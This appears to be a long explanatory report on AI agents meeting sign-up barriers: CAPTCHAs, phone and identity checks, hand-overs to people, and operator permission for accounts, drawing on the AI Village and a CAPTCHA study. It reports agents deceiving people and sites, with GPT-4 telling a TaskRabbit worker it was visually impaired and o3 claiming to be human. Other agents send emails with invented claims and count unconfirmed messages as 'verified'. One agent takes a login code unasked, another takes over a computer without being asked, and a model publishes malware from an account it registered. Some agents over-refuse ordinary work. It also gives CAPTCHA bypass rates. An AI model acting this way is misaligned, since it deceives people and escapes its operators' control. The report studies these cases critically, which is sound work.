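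Other users in the same discussion had different experiences. One reported that the agent had refused to do a CAPTCHA. Another had asked an AI to create a Discord server, and Discord banned them. *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, notes that the claim rests on Reddit screenshots and that nobody had independently verified it. The entry's text is AI-generated, but it describes the evidence correctly.

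Reports that an agent solved a CAPTCHA call for caution, because a recording doesn't necessarily show which part of the system passed the test. In October 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison published a post about a demonstration in which Google's Gemini seemed to solve a CAPTCHA. He retracted it after learning that the company hosting the browser had solved the test while Gemini was still processing it.

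Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. For *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, the company Roundtable tested three models on the picture challenges of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which ask the visitor to pick out matching images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56% and GPT-5 on 28%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both on the team that recruited 39 people. Discord's CAPTCHAs may be harder than Google's, so these results don't prove that the team could have passed them, but they make it less likely that the models were simply unable to solve puzzles.

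### An agent-run company that could not register

Agents outside the Village have met these obstacles too. *The Signup Wall* is a post by Field Notes Studio, which describes itself as a company run entirely by AI agents. Its agents wanted somewhere to publish a blog and reported failures at five services within a short period.

- GitHub and GitLab both presented a puzzle about choosing the correctly rotated image, and the agents could not solve it.
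- Codeberg, another code host, showed them no puzzle but rejected their email address, because the domain was on its list of disposable ones.
- Neocities, a free web host, asked them to drag a piece into a picture, and they could not.
- mail.com, where they went for a more reputable address, showed them a CAPTCHA that never finished loading.

The agents also name codes sent by text message as an obstacle in several of these sign-ups. They argue that the sites were all checking for a person willing to take responsibility for the account, and that skill at other work therefore didn't help.

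This explanation fits some of the failures better than others. A blocklist of disposable email domains doesn't test whether a user is human. People use disposable addresses too, and an agent with an address from a better-known provider might have passed. The mail.com CAPTCHA may have hung because the site distrusted the browser or because the page was broken, and the agents had no way to tell which.

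The agents also present themselves as having answered honestly that no person was behind the account. Yet they mention that they had CAPTCHA-solving services available, which did not cover the Neocities puzzle. They tried to get past the test and failed, rather than declining to claim to be human.

All of this comes from the project itself, and nobody outside it has confirmed the failures or how much of the work the agents did without people. A company that sells the idea of autonomous agents also has reasons to make them look good. But some details look right. The puzzles are of kinds that sites use, and the post is now on Codeberg's own hosting service, so someone must have obtained an account there after the rejection. The agents' stated practice was to hand such sign-ups to a person after a couple of failed tries.

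*I Solved 6 Out of 6 Text CAPTCHAs*, a similar self-report on Dev.to by sami openlife, writing as an autonomous agent, describes an attempt to join Discord. The agent had no trouble with the form and answered six text questions correctly, but an image puzzle then stopped it.

### "Broken Gates": eight agents against four defences

The most systematic evidence comes from *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Florida International University. They built seven login pages, protected them with four widely used defences in various settings, and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests. They checked each result against the page the agent reached and ignored the agent's own report of success. This avoids the main weakness of the Village's record.

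Two of the defences can present puzzles. hCaptcha presents object-recognition or picture tasks, in an easy and a hard version. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows a box to tick or runs a hidden check, and adds a grid of pictures if the result is uncertain. The other two rely mainly on signals the visitor doesn't see. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the usual pass mark. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background, with or without a visible box.

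The researchers first tested seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, running 100 trials for each combination of service and page. They also searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for the four defences and found at least one on 35,786 sites.

| Defence | Share of sites with a defence | Pass rate of solving services |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 67% | 0% to 63%, average 23% |
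| reCAPTCHA v2 | 25% | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 5% | 100% for the six services that offered it |
| hCaptcha | 3% | 100% on easy tasks, 58% and 100% on hard ones, from two services |

The puzzles mostly failed to stop paid services. The invisible score blocked them more often, though one service still passed it 63 times out of 100. The survey of sites probably underestimates how common such defences are, because it covered only landing pages, and sites tend to put these defences on sign-up and login pages.

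The eight agents were Browser-Use, Skyvern, Manus, OpenManus, SeeAct, BrowserOS, Perplexity's Comet and NanoBrowser. The researchers tried six of them as their makers supply them, with 20 attempts at each defence and an instruction to log in and solve any challenge they met. The results varied enormously:

- Manus passed none of its 20 attempts on any defence. It often found the test and interacted with it but could not complete it.
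- BrowserOS, which is a browser with a built-in agent, also often found the puzzles without being able to finish them.
- Browser-Use and Skyvern, running as cloud services, got past both hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2, though some of the harder hCaptcha puzzles defeated the agents. Both also passed Turnstile in at least one of its versions.
- NanoBrowser, a browser extension, passed the hidden version of reCAPTCHA v2 every time. It was the only one of the six to clear reCAPTCHA v3 consistently.
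- Comet declined every trial. It would not fill in or submit the login forms, and it cited concerns about bypassing authentication.

Manus and Comet both had no successes. Manus tried and failed, while Comet refused, which the researchers attribute to a deliberate safety policy. Pass rates alone would make the two look equally incapable.

Some CAPTCHA failures also resemble the Village agents' trouble with ordinary forms. Ousat and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which seven models recognised the objects in CAPTCHA pictures well. But on six kinds of puzzle that required exact positions, a particular order or careful counting, the models succeeded on their first try less than 20% of the time. They often described the right target but gave coordinates that missed it.

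The invisible defences give the agent nothing to solve. To find out what these defences react to, the researchers gave each agent the same task in four set-ups, changing only the browser. Browser-Use and Skyvern each failed reCAPTCHA v3 on all 20 attempts in three of the set-ups and passed at least 18 of 20 in the fourth. The defence assesses the visit as a whole, so a failure is weak evidence about the agent's abilities.

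This also limits how much an agent's honesty matters. Sites that use an invisible score, by far the most common defence in the survey, don't ask visitors to state that they are human, so an agent as scrupulous as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would never reach the point of refusing.

The researchers used their own login pages, not real sign-up pages, which often add email, phone or document checks. They also explicitly told their agents to solve any challenge, an instruction the Village's agents usually don't get. Twenty attempts are enough to tell a 0% success rate from one near 100%, but not to rank the agents in between. The study is good evidence that a CAPTCHA alone no longer reliably keeps software out, but it doesn't measure how often an agent can open an account from start to finish.

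Platforms have good reason to keep such checks, despite their failures. Ousat and colleagues cite a study that watched bots for seven months and found that 57% were plainly malicious. A sign-up page has few ways to tell a charity's fundraising agent from those bots.

### Phone codes and identity documents

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a note by the web standards body W3C, describes the purpose of a CAPTCHA as establishing that the user is a human and not a robot. An agent that can do what people do may pass such a test, but phone and document checks require things that better vision or reasoning can't provide, such as a phone line or a passport.

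Twitter's response to o1 was of this kind. Even an agent that could solve every picture puzzle would have needed a phone or a code that someone had saved earlier.

Binksmith described a stricter case in mid-2025, when he was planning the merchandise contest. On *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that Redbubble required a verified PayPal account, and that setting up payment involved scanning an identity document. He said there had to be some "legal human behind it". Shops handle money, so someone has to be answerable for taxes, refunds and fraud, and an agent can't be.

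The staff solved the identity problem by lending the agents Binksmith's details, but o3 still got stuck on Redbubble's CAPTCHAs. Identity requirements and CAPTCHAs are separate obstacles, so an agent that gets past one can still be stopped by the other.

One weakness of document and phone checks is that they usually happen only once. Field Notes Studio estimates that a person needs about two minutes to complete such a sign-up, after which the agents use the account alone. The platform then has a real phone number or name on file, but the account is run by software it would have rejected at sign-up.

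## When do agents ask people for help with logins?

A person can complete most sign-up checks in a few minutes, so a stuck agent's obvious option is to ask for help. Commercial browser agents ask the user who gave them the task. The Village's agents don't have a single user, but at various times they could ask viewers in the chat, write to the staff, or ask each other or strangers online.

Agents often didn't ask anyone for help. In the last week of January 2026, the staff told the agents to create and promote a personality quiz. AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!* reports that on the second day the agents searched for social media logins and found none, although at least two Village agents had held Twitter accounts in 2025. They promoted the quiz from a GitHub discussion page instead. According to the model-written summary, blocked agents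 tended to document the obstacle in detail rather than look for another route.

### Viewers in the chat

Viewers could help quickly, but they had no responsibility for the result. They urged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tick the "I'm not a robot" box at which it had stopped. During the merch contest they invented market trends, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only agent to design products to match. In a holiday week that June, as AI Digest tells it, the agents narrowly avoided a "jailbreak" by a user who was pushing an esoteric productivity framework. (A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its rules.)

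Viewers also had to rely on the agents' own descriptions of their problems, which could be wrong. On the first day of the merch contest, Gemini got stuck on a sign-up form, blamed the password manager in its Firefox browser and asked for help. The human editor of Gemini's memoir, which AI Digest published, noted that the password manager was not at fault, so anyone who acted on Gemini's request would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

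Help worked better in August 2025, during another holiday. The agents had built a form to collect environmental data and spent two days failing to share a link to it. Only o3 could open the form. A human then found the right address, but the agents soon discovered that those using one version of Firefox couldn't type in the form's fields.

### The staff and the help address

The staff could repair an agent's computer or lend it a person's details, but they couldn't change other companies' decisions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the help address about o1's suspension from Reddit, which the staff couldn't lift.

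Help from the staff did not always solve the problem. During the quiz week, Gemini 2.5 Pro's command-line tool kept returning the same error and its terminal filled with garbled text. Its first attempt to email for help also failed. The staff tried several fixes and suggested a different way of using the tool, but Gemini reported that it was "still completely blocked". The fault was probably real, since AI Digest describes the error returning after each repair, but Gemini's history of mistaking its own misclicks for bugs must have made its reports harder to assess.

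### Other agents

The agents could also ask each other for help. In a week of mutual "therapy" that began on 29 September 2025, they wrote a playbook for recurring problems and coached each other to stop repeating actions that weren't working.

AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a case in more detail. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a "Plea for Help from a Trapped AI", and the staff fixed its computer and talked with it. In 2026, it wrote a manifesto about a hostile intelligence it believed was operating through its system. This time the staff asked the other agents to help over chat, and allowed them to take over Gemini's computer if Gemini asked.

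Gemini 3.1 Pro moved to take over the computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed dismantling its own firewall, and several agents urged it to stop. Nine minutes into the conversation, it had accepted that nobody was attacking it. Its notes still included the correction a week later, but it was no better at using a computer and now blamed bugs for everything.

The agents had corrected a false belief, which helps when an agent wrongly thinks a site has locked it out. But they couldn't have supplied a phone number or a passport, because they don't have those either.

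### The password that Gemini tweeted

Gemini 2.5 Pro made its worst request for help during the June 2025 holiday week, when the agents had no assigned goal. It was having trouble with its browser, so it used its existing Twitter account to ask for technical support and accidentally included its password in the public post. Twitter suspended the account. Gemini then spent three days examining Firefox's source code from the command line until it fixed the browser problem without outside help.

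AI Digest describes all this in one model-written sentence. It doesn't identify the account the password belonged to, though the Twitter account is the most likely one, and it doesn't establish that the post caused the suspension. Twitter may have reacted to the exposed password, to someone else's use of it, or to automated behaviour unrelated to the post.

Either way, a person describing a login problem in a hurry could make the same mistake. An agent can also make it because its password is in its notes, in the same text as everything else it knows about the problem, and is easy to copy across when the agent writes a full description of its situation.

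A reviewer might have caught the post, but the staff's approval tool for outreach arrived only ten months later.

### Who vouched for the agents on Moltbook

Two Village agents needed a person's help to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that requires a human to claim each agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 registered in January 2026, Binksmith, an employee of the Village's operator, completed the final verification step.

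A person with the GitHub username AliKelDev verified Gemini 3.1 Pro's account by posting on X. The same person later donated to the April 2026 fundraiser.

AI Digest doesn't reproduce the post. Since the step was meant to attach a human to the agent, the post showed at most that the holder of a particular X account was willing to claim Gemini. It couldn't show that AliKelDev controlled the agent, because Sage ran it, set its goals and could switch it off. A Moltbook user who wanted to complain about Gemini's behaviour would have found someone with no control over it.

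The summary doesn't mention Village staff playing any part in this verification, or how Gemini and AliKelDev found each other. Gemini may have asked for help, or AliKelDev may have offered it. Staff may also have known about the arrangement. The screenshots and chat log from the sign-up might clarify this.

Sometimes an outsider only had to correct an assumption. In the same fundraiser, GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel. A supporter, Minuteandone, told it that it could, and it then published the campaign's videos on its own channel. If GPT-5.4 had tried the sign-up page first, it might not have needed help.

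### Hand-over in commercial agents

A hand-over is when an agent stops and asks a person to complete a step. OpenAI built hand-overs into Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. The announcement, *Introducing Operator*, says OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. The user then controlled the agent's browser directly, and OpenAI said Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed during that time. When the user finished, the agent carried on in the logged-in browser.

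This arrangement keeps the password from the model, so the model can't later copy it into a public post as Gemini did. A person also answers the CAPTCHA, but the site lets in a browser that software will then operate. One-time phone and document checks have the same weakness.

OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and kept the option for users to take over the browser. But in the episode PC Gamer covered that month, ChatGPT Agent ticked Cloudflare's checkbox without handing over to the user. Training an agent to stop makes it more likely to stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will hand over at every check. The agent has to recognise the check first, and a box that needs one click looks much like any other button.

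Anthropic's documentation for computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, leaves more to the developer. It advises developers to have a person confirm consequential decisions, such as agreeing to terms of service. According to the documentation, Anthropic also limits Claude's ability to create accounts on social media platforms. That limit can't be a complete block, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a Twitter account in the Village. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for Chrome. Claude worked inside the user's own browser, where the user was often already logged in, and asked before actions such as buying, publishing or sharing personal data.

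Google said in a December 2025 security post that Chrome asks for the user's permission before its agent signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager. The user approves the login without having to type anything, and the model never sees the password. For developers who build agents on its computer-use model, Google listed bypassing CAPTCHAs among the high-risk actions that its safety controls should help prevent.

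The companies' designs from 2024 and 2025 involve the person at different points in the login process. Operator's user logged in personally, Chrome's user approves the login, and a user of the Claude extension may have logged in days earlier. The last arrangement is the most convenient, but the user gets the least warning that an agent is about to use a particular account. These products change often, so any of these details may be out of date.

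A service can also build a hand-over to a person into its sign-up process. According to its launch post on HN Showcase, agent.email, which gives agents their own mailboxes, does this. An agent signs up with its human's email address and then has to email that person to ask for a code. Until the person replies with the code, the agent can't email anyone else. The agent supplies the address, so the design depends on the recipient refusing to send the code for an agent they don't recognise.

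### The worker who asked whether he was dealing with a robot

The best-known case of an AI asking for help with a CAPTCHA comes from a safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with early access to the model, tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself without help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and reason in steps, and concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

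In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, apparently half in jest, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the solution.

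People had arranged much of this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who examined the test in a 2023 essay, pointed out that GPT-4 had no web browser, that a researcher carried out its steps on the site, and that the idea of using TaskRabbit came with human prompting. The test is therefore poor evidence that a model left alone in 2023 would have hired someone, but it is better evidence about the lie, because the model made up the excuse itself when the worker asked.

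The worker had asked the one question that mattered to him, and GPT-4's lie denied him an informed choice about whether to help software past a test designed to keep it out. When o3 declared itself human on the Hacker News form in 2025, it made a false statement to a website, but GPT-4 lied to a person who was about to act on its answer.

### Instinct and the login code

By September 2026, several companies were selling personal agents that run errands for users, who were giving them email logins and card details, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. One of these agents is Instinct, which people instruct by text message. It runs on a cloud computer that has a browser, the user's connected accounts and stored passwords.

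In Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, the tester asked Instinct to cancel a Google AI subscription. Instinct asked him for his two-factor code, the short code that a service requires in addition to a password. When that didn't work, it asked him to put his Google password in its vault, and then it cancelled the subscription. The tester considered this a big caveat, but both requests were explicit, and he could have refused them.

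In 2026, Business Insider reported a contrasting case in which an Instinct agent took a login code from its user's mailbox without asking. A site normally takes such a code as evidence that the account holder is trying to log in, but here it showed only that something with access to the mailbox was. The user had presumably let Instinct read their email, but people grant that access for tasks like finding a receipt or drafting a reply, and few would expect it to cover logging in elsewhere.

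One report isn't enough to show how often this happens. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, the agent usually texts the user for the code and then enters it on the site. Fingerprint sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in making agents look hard to spot, but its description of the request matches the tester's experience.

### What makes a request honest

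An agent that asks honestly for login help tells the person that it is an AI, what it needs, and why. GPT-4 concealed that it was an AI. The Instinct agent in Business Insider's report made no request, so its user could not consider what it needed or why.

A helper who knows that an agent is asking can refuse to vouch for software. If they also know exactly what it needs, they can limit the risk, since a two-factor code works once and a password works until someone changes it. Instinct's second request was open, but it asked for much more than the first. Knowing the reason for the request lets the helper judge whether the login serves the task they had in mind.

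An agent can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. Gemini, for example, seems to have believed that Firefox's password manager was blocking its sign-up. A useful request therefore also includes what the agent saw, such as the error message or a screenshot without passwords, so the helper can check the agent's explanation before acting on it.

An agent can be honest with the person helping it and still not tell the platform that it is an agent. Fingerprint reports that Instinct doesn't identify itself to the sites it visits, even when its user has knowingly supplied the login code. To the site, the login looks like a customer entering the correct code.

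## Which sign-ups did the goal allow, and which went beyond it?

Nobody at Sage told GPT-5.4 to open a YouTube channel during the 2026 fundraiser or told it not to. The same seems to be true of many accounts that the Village's agents registered themselves. To judge these sign-ups, we need to ask separately whether the operator allowed them and whether the platform did.

An operator can allow a sign-up to different degrees:

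- It orders the sign-up outright.
- It sets a goal that plainly requires an account, as a contest between online shops requires one with a service that hosts shops.
- It sets a goal for which an account would be useful but not necessary.
- It has given an instruction that the sign-up would break.

A sanctioned sign-up is one that the operator ordered or the goal plainly required. Most disagreement concerns the merely useful account.

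Each platform decides whether agents may sign up, and states its rules in its terms of service and sometimes on the sign-up page. Sage can tell an agent to open a shop, but only the company hosting the shop can accept the agent as a customer. The merch contest required a shop, for example, but Redbubble required a legal person behind each one. Conversely, a site for agents may accept one whose operator has told it to stop opening accounts.

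An agent told to open an account can still go beyond its instructions by inventing a person to hold it. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how o3, when its memory file was new, was asked to make a Twitter account, got stuck, and proposed a made-up name and password. Tekofsky suspects that after compressing its notes a few times, o3 would forget that it had invented such details.

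### How the wording of a goal settles the matter

The staff's opening messages almost never mention accounts, so which sign-ups a goal allowed has to be inferred from the outcome the staff asked for. The wording of the goals comes from AI Digest and its goal pages. The last column below is an interpretation of that wording, since Sage didn't specify which sign-ups were allowed.

| Wording of the goal | Date | Account the goal required |
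|---|---|---|
| "raise as much money as you can" | April 2025, April 2026 | Somewhere to collect donations |
| "Create your own merch store" | June 2025 | A shop |
| "Take a bunch of personality tests!" | September 2025 | Probably none |
| "build your own personal website" | October 2025 | Web hosting |
| "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" | October 2025 | None in particular |
| "Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!" | March 2026 | Accounts on sites where agents gather |

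A goal to raise "as much as you can" has no end point. An agent told to build a website is done once the site is online, and then has no reason to register anywhere else. A fundraising agent can always join another forum that might bring in a donation, so nearly any account is useful to it, though hardly any are necessary.

Binksmith's opening message for the 2026 fundraiser, which AI Digest reproduces, narrowed the task a little. He recommended a widely known charity, reminded the agents that they were a team, and told them that the agents in the Village's other chat room would not take part. He didn't say which websites they could use.

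### Five accounts

The 2025 JustGiving page is the easiest sign-up to defend under the operator's goal, which was to raise as much as possible. The agents could have sent donors straight to the charity's website without a page of their own, but then nobody could have counted what they raised. Whether JustGiving would have approved is less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met an "I'm not a robot" box there, which suggests that JustGiving didn't want software filling in the form, though it may have had no view on a charity page that software ran under a nonprofit's supervision. Tekofsky's recap mentions no complaint from JustGiving.

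o1's Reddit account was merely useful, since the goal didn't mention social media. The staff could watch o1 collecting comment karma, and nothing in the recap suggests that they objected, though Reddit suspended the account. The plan would have been awkward even if Reddit had allowed it, because users would have been awarding karma to comments that o1 wrote mainly to qualify for posting appeals later.

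The attempt to open an OnlyFans page went beyond the goal and was also a problem for the platform. OnlyFans is a subscription site best known for adult content, and Tekofsky writes that viewers in the chat "inspired" the agents to attempt a page there. She doesn't name the agent or mention how far it got. The page might have raised money, but so might many other things, and the viewers weren't the operator. Sage let them into the chat, where they also got agents to play Wordle and a drawing game called Gartic Phone, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, but that didn't give them authority to change the goal. Tekofsky then jokes that the staff had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned, so they evidently saw a problem with what viewers were asking for. A site that sells adult content also needs to know that its creators are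 adults, which an agent can't prove because it has no age.

The goal allowed the agents to join ClawPrint but set no limit on how much they could do there. They had joined by the end of the week in which the staff asked them to interact with outside agents. The staff's message, as AI Digest quotes it, pointed to the many semi-autonomous agents that had appeared since the launch of OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. The Village's agents could hardly meet them without joining the sites they used, including ClawPrint. One Opus model went on to write 99.9% of the comments there.

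GPT-5.4's YouTube channel was useful but not necessary, though Sage's staff came close to encouraging it. On 15 April 2026 Tekofsky told the team to "apply all your creativity" to the campaign, and a channel for its promotional videos fits that well. The channel also looks fine on YouTube's side, because GPT-5.4 added it to a Google account that Sage had already issued.

GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't make a YouTube channel, and the supporter Minuteandone corrected it. The summary doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.4 thought YouTube would stop it or thought it wasn't allowed. Any viewer could correct a mistake about how YouTube works. But if GPT-5.4 believed that Sage had forbidden it to open a channel, only Sage could properly correct that, and an agent that accepted a stranger's word on it would be easy to mislead. The advice was harmless here, but in 2025 viewers' encouragement had also led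 to the OnlyFans attempt.

### The emails of late 2025

Sage eventually set a limit for its agents, but on contacting people rather than opening accounts. The trouble began in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. They built an online tool for checking eligibility for benefits and wanted to promote it on Reddit. When Reddit blocked them, they turned to email, which every agent already had through its Google account.

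Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, first to charities about the benefits tool and then, for their next goal, to games journalists about a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, a charity that works on hunger and poverty, turned the tool down in two replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. The claim became more exaggerated until, according to Kozobarich, agents were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The agents also invented testimonials from teachers for the puzzle game.

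Tekofsky reports that the agents also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. She contrasts the Claudes with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven, with some of the same false claims as the Claudes', and she thinks it might have got worse if it had sent dozens. This makes it hard to separate a model's honesty from the number of emails it sent.

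The staff didn't change the rules after this. On 22 December they set a new goal, to do "random acts of kindness". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message. The agents were to do as many acts as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

So the staff did ask for contact with strangers. Thank-you emails were an obvious way to do it, and the agents sent a great many. By Christmas Eve they had counted 118 "verified" acts, but the checks they had devised confirmed only that the emails were in the Sent folder. Hardly any recipients had replied, and AI Digest's summary mentions one confirmed warm response, from a chair-caning business. Almost none of the 118 therefore counted under the staff's definition. GPT-5.2 wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line of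 one message, although a reply was the only evidence that would have made it count.

On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike published the email with a furious response. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't a kindness, and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this among themselves.

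Simon Willison reconstructed the Pike episode from the Village's public logs. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), he objects that Sage let the agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. He thinks only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He considers the mistakes in the emails beside the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes.

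Willison also criticised the signature. The email came from "Claude Opus 4.5", and he had seen people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. The same confusion can arise with any account that carries a model's name, such as Claude Opus 4.6's fundraising page on Every.org. The message to Pike did name the AI Village and link to it, but lower down, where angry readers can miss it.

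Binksmith replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't thought hard about the question. He conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. He still thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. That may be true for each person, but the agents were sending dozens of emails a day, and none of the recipients had agreed to take part.

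As a first remedy, Sage's Binksmith told the agents on 26 December not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents switched to preparing contributions to open-source software, and within the hour he banned code submissions and comments on GitHub as well.

Willison initially thought that Sage should have cut off the agents' email instead of relying on instructions, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail somewhere else. An agent that did so to keep emailing strangers would be the clearest example of a sign-up that gets around an instruction its operator had just given, even if the webmail company had no objection and the account was useful for the goal. The published accounts of that week don't describe any agent doing this.

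### What the approval tool covers

In April 2026 Sage replaced the flat ban with the approval tool. Binksmith explains that an agent submits the recipient and the content, and staff approve the request if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Sage chose that criterion because the agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or didn't consider it at all. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

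As Binksmith describes it, the tool doesn't cover opening accounts, so an agent can register on a forum for people without asking but must ask before it posts there. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, another discussion site. Tekofsky doesn't mention whether the agent had approval or had to register first. Under this rule, only the posting would have needed a request.

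The tool also can't stop an agent from going ahead without approval. If staff turn down a request, the system prompts the agent not to proceed, but the agent still has its browser and email. This depends on agents following instructions, which they mostly seem to do. They stopped at once when Binksmith announced the ban in December.

According to AI Digest, the GPT-5.6 models, which joined in summer 2026, restrict their own outreach more tightly than their prompts do. One of them, Luna, filled its notes with rules against messaging anyone, although its assigned goal was outreach to other AI agents. An agent that avoids every doubtful contact bothers strangers less, but it may also fail to do its job.

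### Does a loose goal carry permission to open accounts?

That leaves accounts that were useful but not required, like o1's on Reddit. On one view, close to how Sage has run the Village, giving an agent a goal also gives it permission to use the ordinary ways of reaching that goal. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a fundraiser doesn't expect to be consulted about each website the assistant signs up for. Similarly, when one person acts for another, the law usually treats authority to do a job as including the steps that go with it.

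Sage gave the agents Google accounts because, as Binksmith told Willison, they need to interact with the real world if anyone is to learn whether they can run a shop or organise an event. He mentions, without any sign of disapproval, that agents have used the accounts to join other services.

Requiring permission also slows the agents down. On 26 December they built a website where people could ask for help, so that they would help only those who wanted it. They sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval and kept checking their email that afternoon while they finished the site, but no answer came that day. The Village then ran four hours a day, so one slow reply can use up a good part of a week's work.

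The best reply is that a human assistant knows what the employer would mind, and nobody can yet assume that an agent does. Email is a very ordinary tool, and the kindness goal practically called for it, but the staff still had to ban it within the week. They hadn't foreseen the reaction themselves. An operator that says nothing may approve, or may not have thought about the matter. A goal of doing as much as possible makes this worse, because one more account is always useful.

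The opposing view extends Willison's argument about email to accounts. On this view, an agent needs explicit permission each time it opens an account, because doing so commits other people. The platform has to host the account and deal with complaints about it, and other users may come to rely on whoever seems to be behind it.

Claude Opus 4.6 took a loan of 5,000 mana on its Manifold account. AI Digest lists a post about the loan, and the post's title says the borrower bet it all on tennis and refuses to repay. In August 2026 Manifold users were writing to a different agent, Claude Opus 4.5, through its Substack, with proposals for paying the loan back. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 suspected social engineering, a trick to manipulate it. Strangers had lent play money to one agent's account and ended up seeking repayment from an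 agent that had never borrowed anything. An operator that has to approve each account at least knows that the account exists and can answer for it.

The best reply is that an operator's approval does little to protect those other people. Sage's staff wrote the kindness goal and would surely have approved the ClawPrint account too. The harm came from the account's comments rather than the sign-up, so it makes more sense to review what agents do with accounts, as Sage's tool partly does. Asking permission for every sign-up could also teach agents to be timid, and Luna and GPT-5.4 have already been timid without such a rule.

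That reply is convincing for a free account on a site that accepts agents. It is much weaker when signing up involves a commitment, such as giving a real person's identity, agreeing to pay, or declaring that the account holder is human, because the agent has done the doubtful thing before it posts anything a reviewer could read. Explicit permission seems worth the delay in those cases. For other accounts, it would probably be enough for the agent to tell its operator which ones it has opened. Even those reports need checking in the Village, where o3 once insisted that it owned a Typeform account belonging to Claude Opus 4.

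### Rules written in advance

An operator can also write such limits down before the agent starts. The self-described Claude agent whose email Schneier published in September 2026 said it had a rented server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity verification, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

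The rules let the agent register on any website but forbid particular ways of getting in. This would suit a goal as loose as the Village's, because nobody can predict which services an agent will try to use.

These rules would also have changed some of the Village's own cases. A rule against using the operator's identity would have kept the agents from using Binksmith's details in the merch contest, which would have ruled out some of the shops. The rule about claiming to be human would have forbidden GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker. It is less clear whether that rule covers the "not a robot" box that o3 ticked on Hacker News, because a checkbox may not count as someone sincerely asking.

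The rules also don't cover CAPTCHAs. They forbid defeating identity verification, but a CAPTCHA doesn't establish who anyone is. The agent listed CAPTCHAs separately from identity verification, among the things that had stopped it. It reported that identity verification hadn't blocked it once in twenty hours, because other obstacles always came first. So its report shows little about whether it would have followed the identity rules under pressure.

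The rules also cover only the operator's side. They don't tell the agent to check whether a site accepts automated accounts, and many sites turned it away. The agent did say it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, so readers would not have mistaken it for a person.

A second email in the same Schneier post describes an agent that gave more weight to what the platforms wanted. It had read the application questions on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 required an application, and eight of those included text meant to catch software. The agent wrote that it had applied to none of them, because answering as if the question were meant for it would be "the exact behaviour the question exists to catch." The email doesn't mention any instruction to hold back.

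The two messages may not have come from agents acting on their own. When a commenter suggested that people could be posing as autonomous agents, Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both messages read like AI writing. A person could still have chosen the subject, edited the text or decided not to apply.

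## Have agents opened accounts their operators never intended?

Agents opened accounts their operators hadn't intended in at least two security tests in 2026. In the better-documented case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install most Python software, and used it to publish malware. Anthropic hadn't asked for the account, but it also hadn't forbidden the model from opening one, because it thought the model couldn't reach any website.

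### The PyPI account

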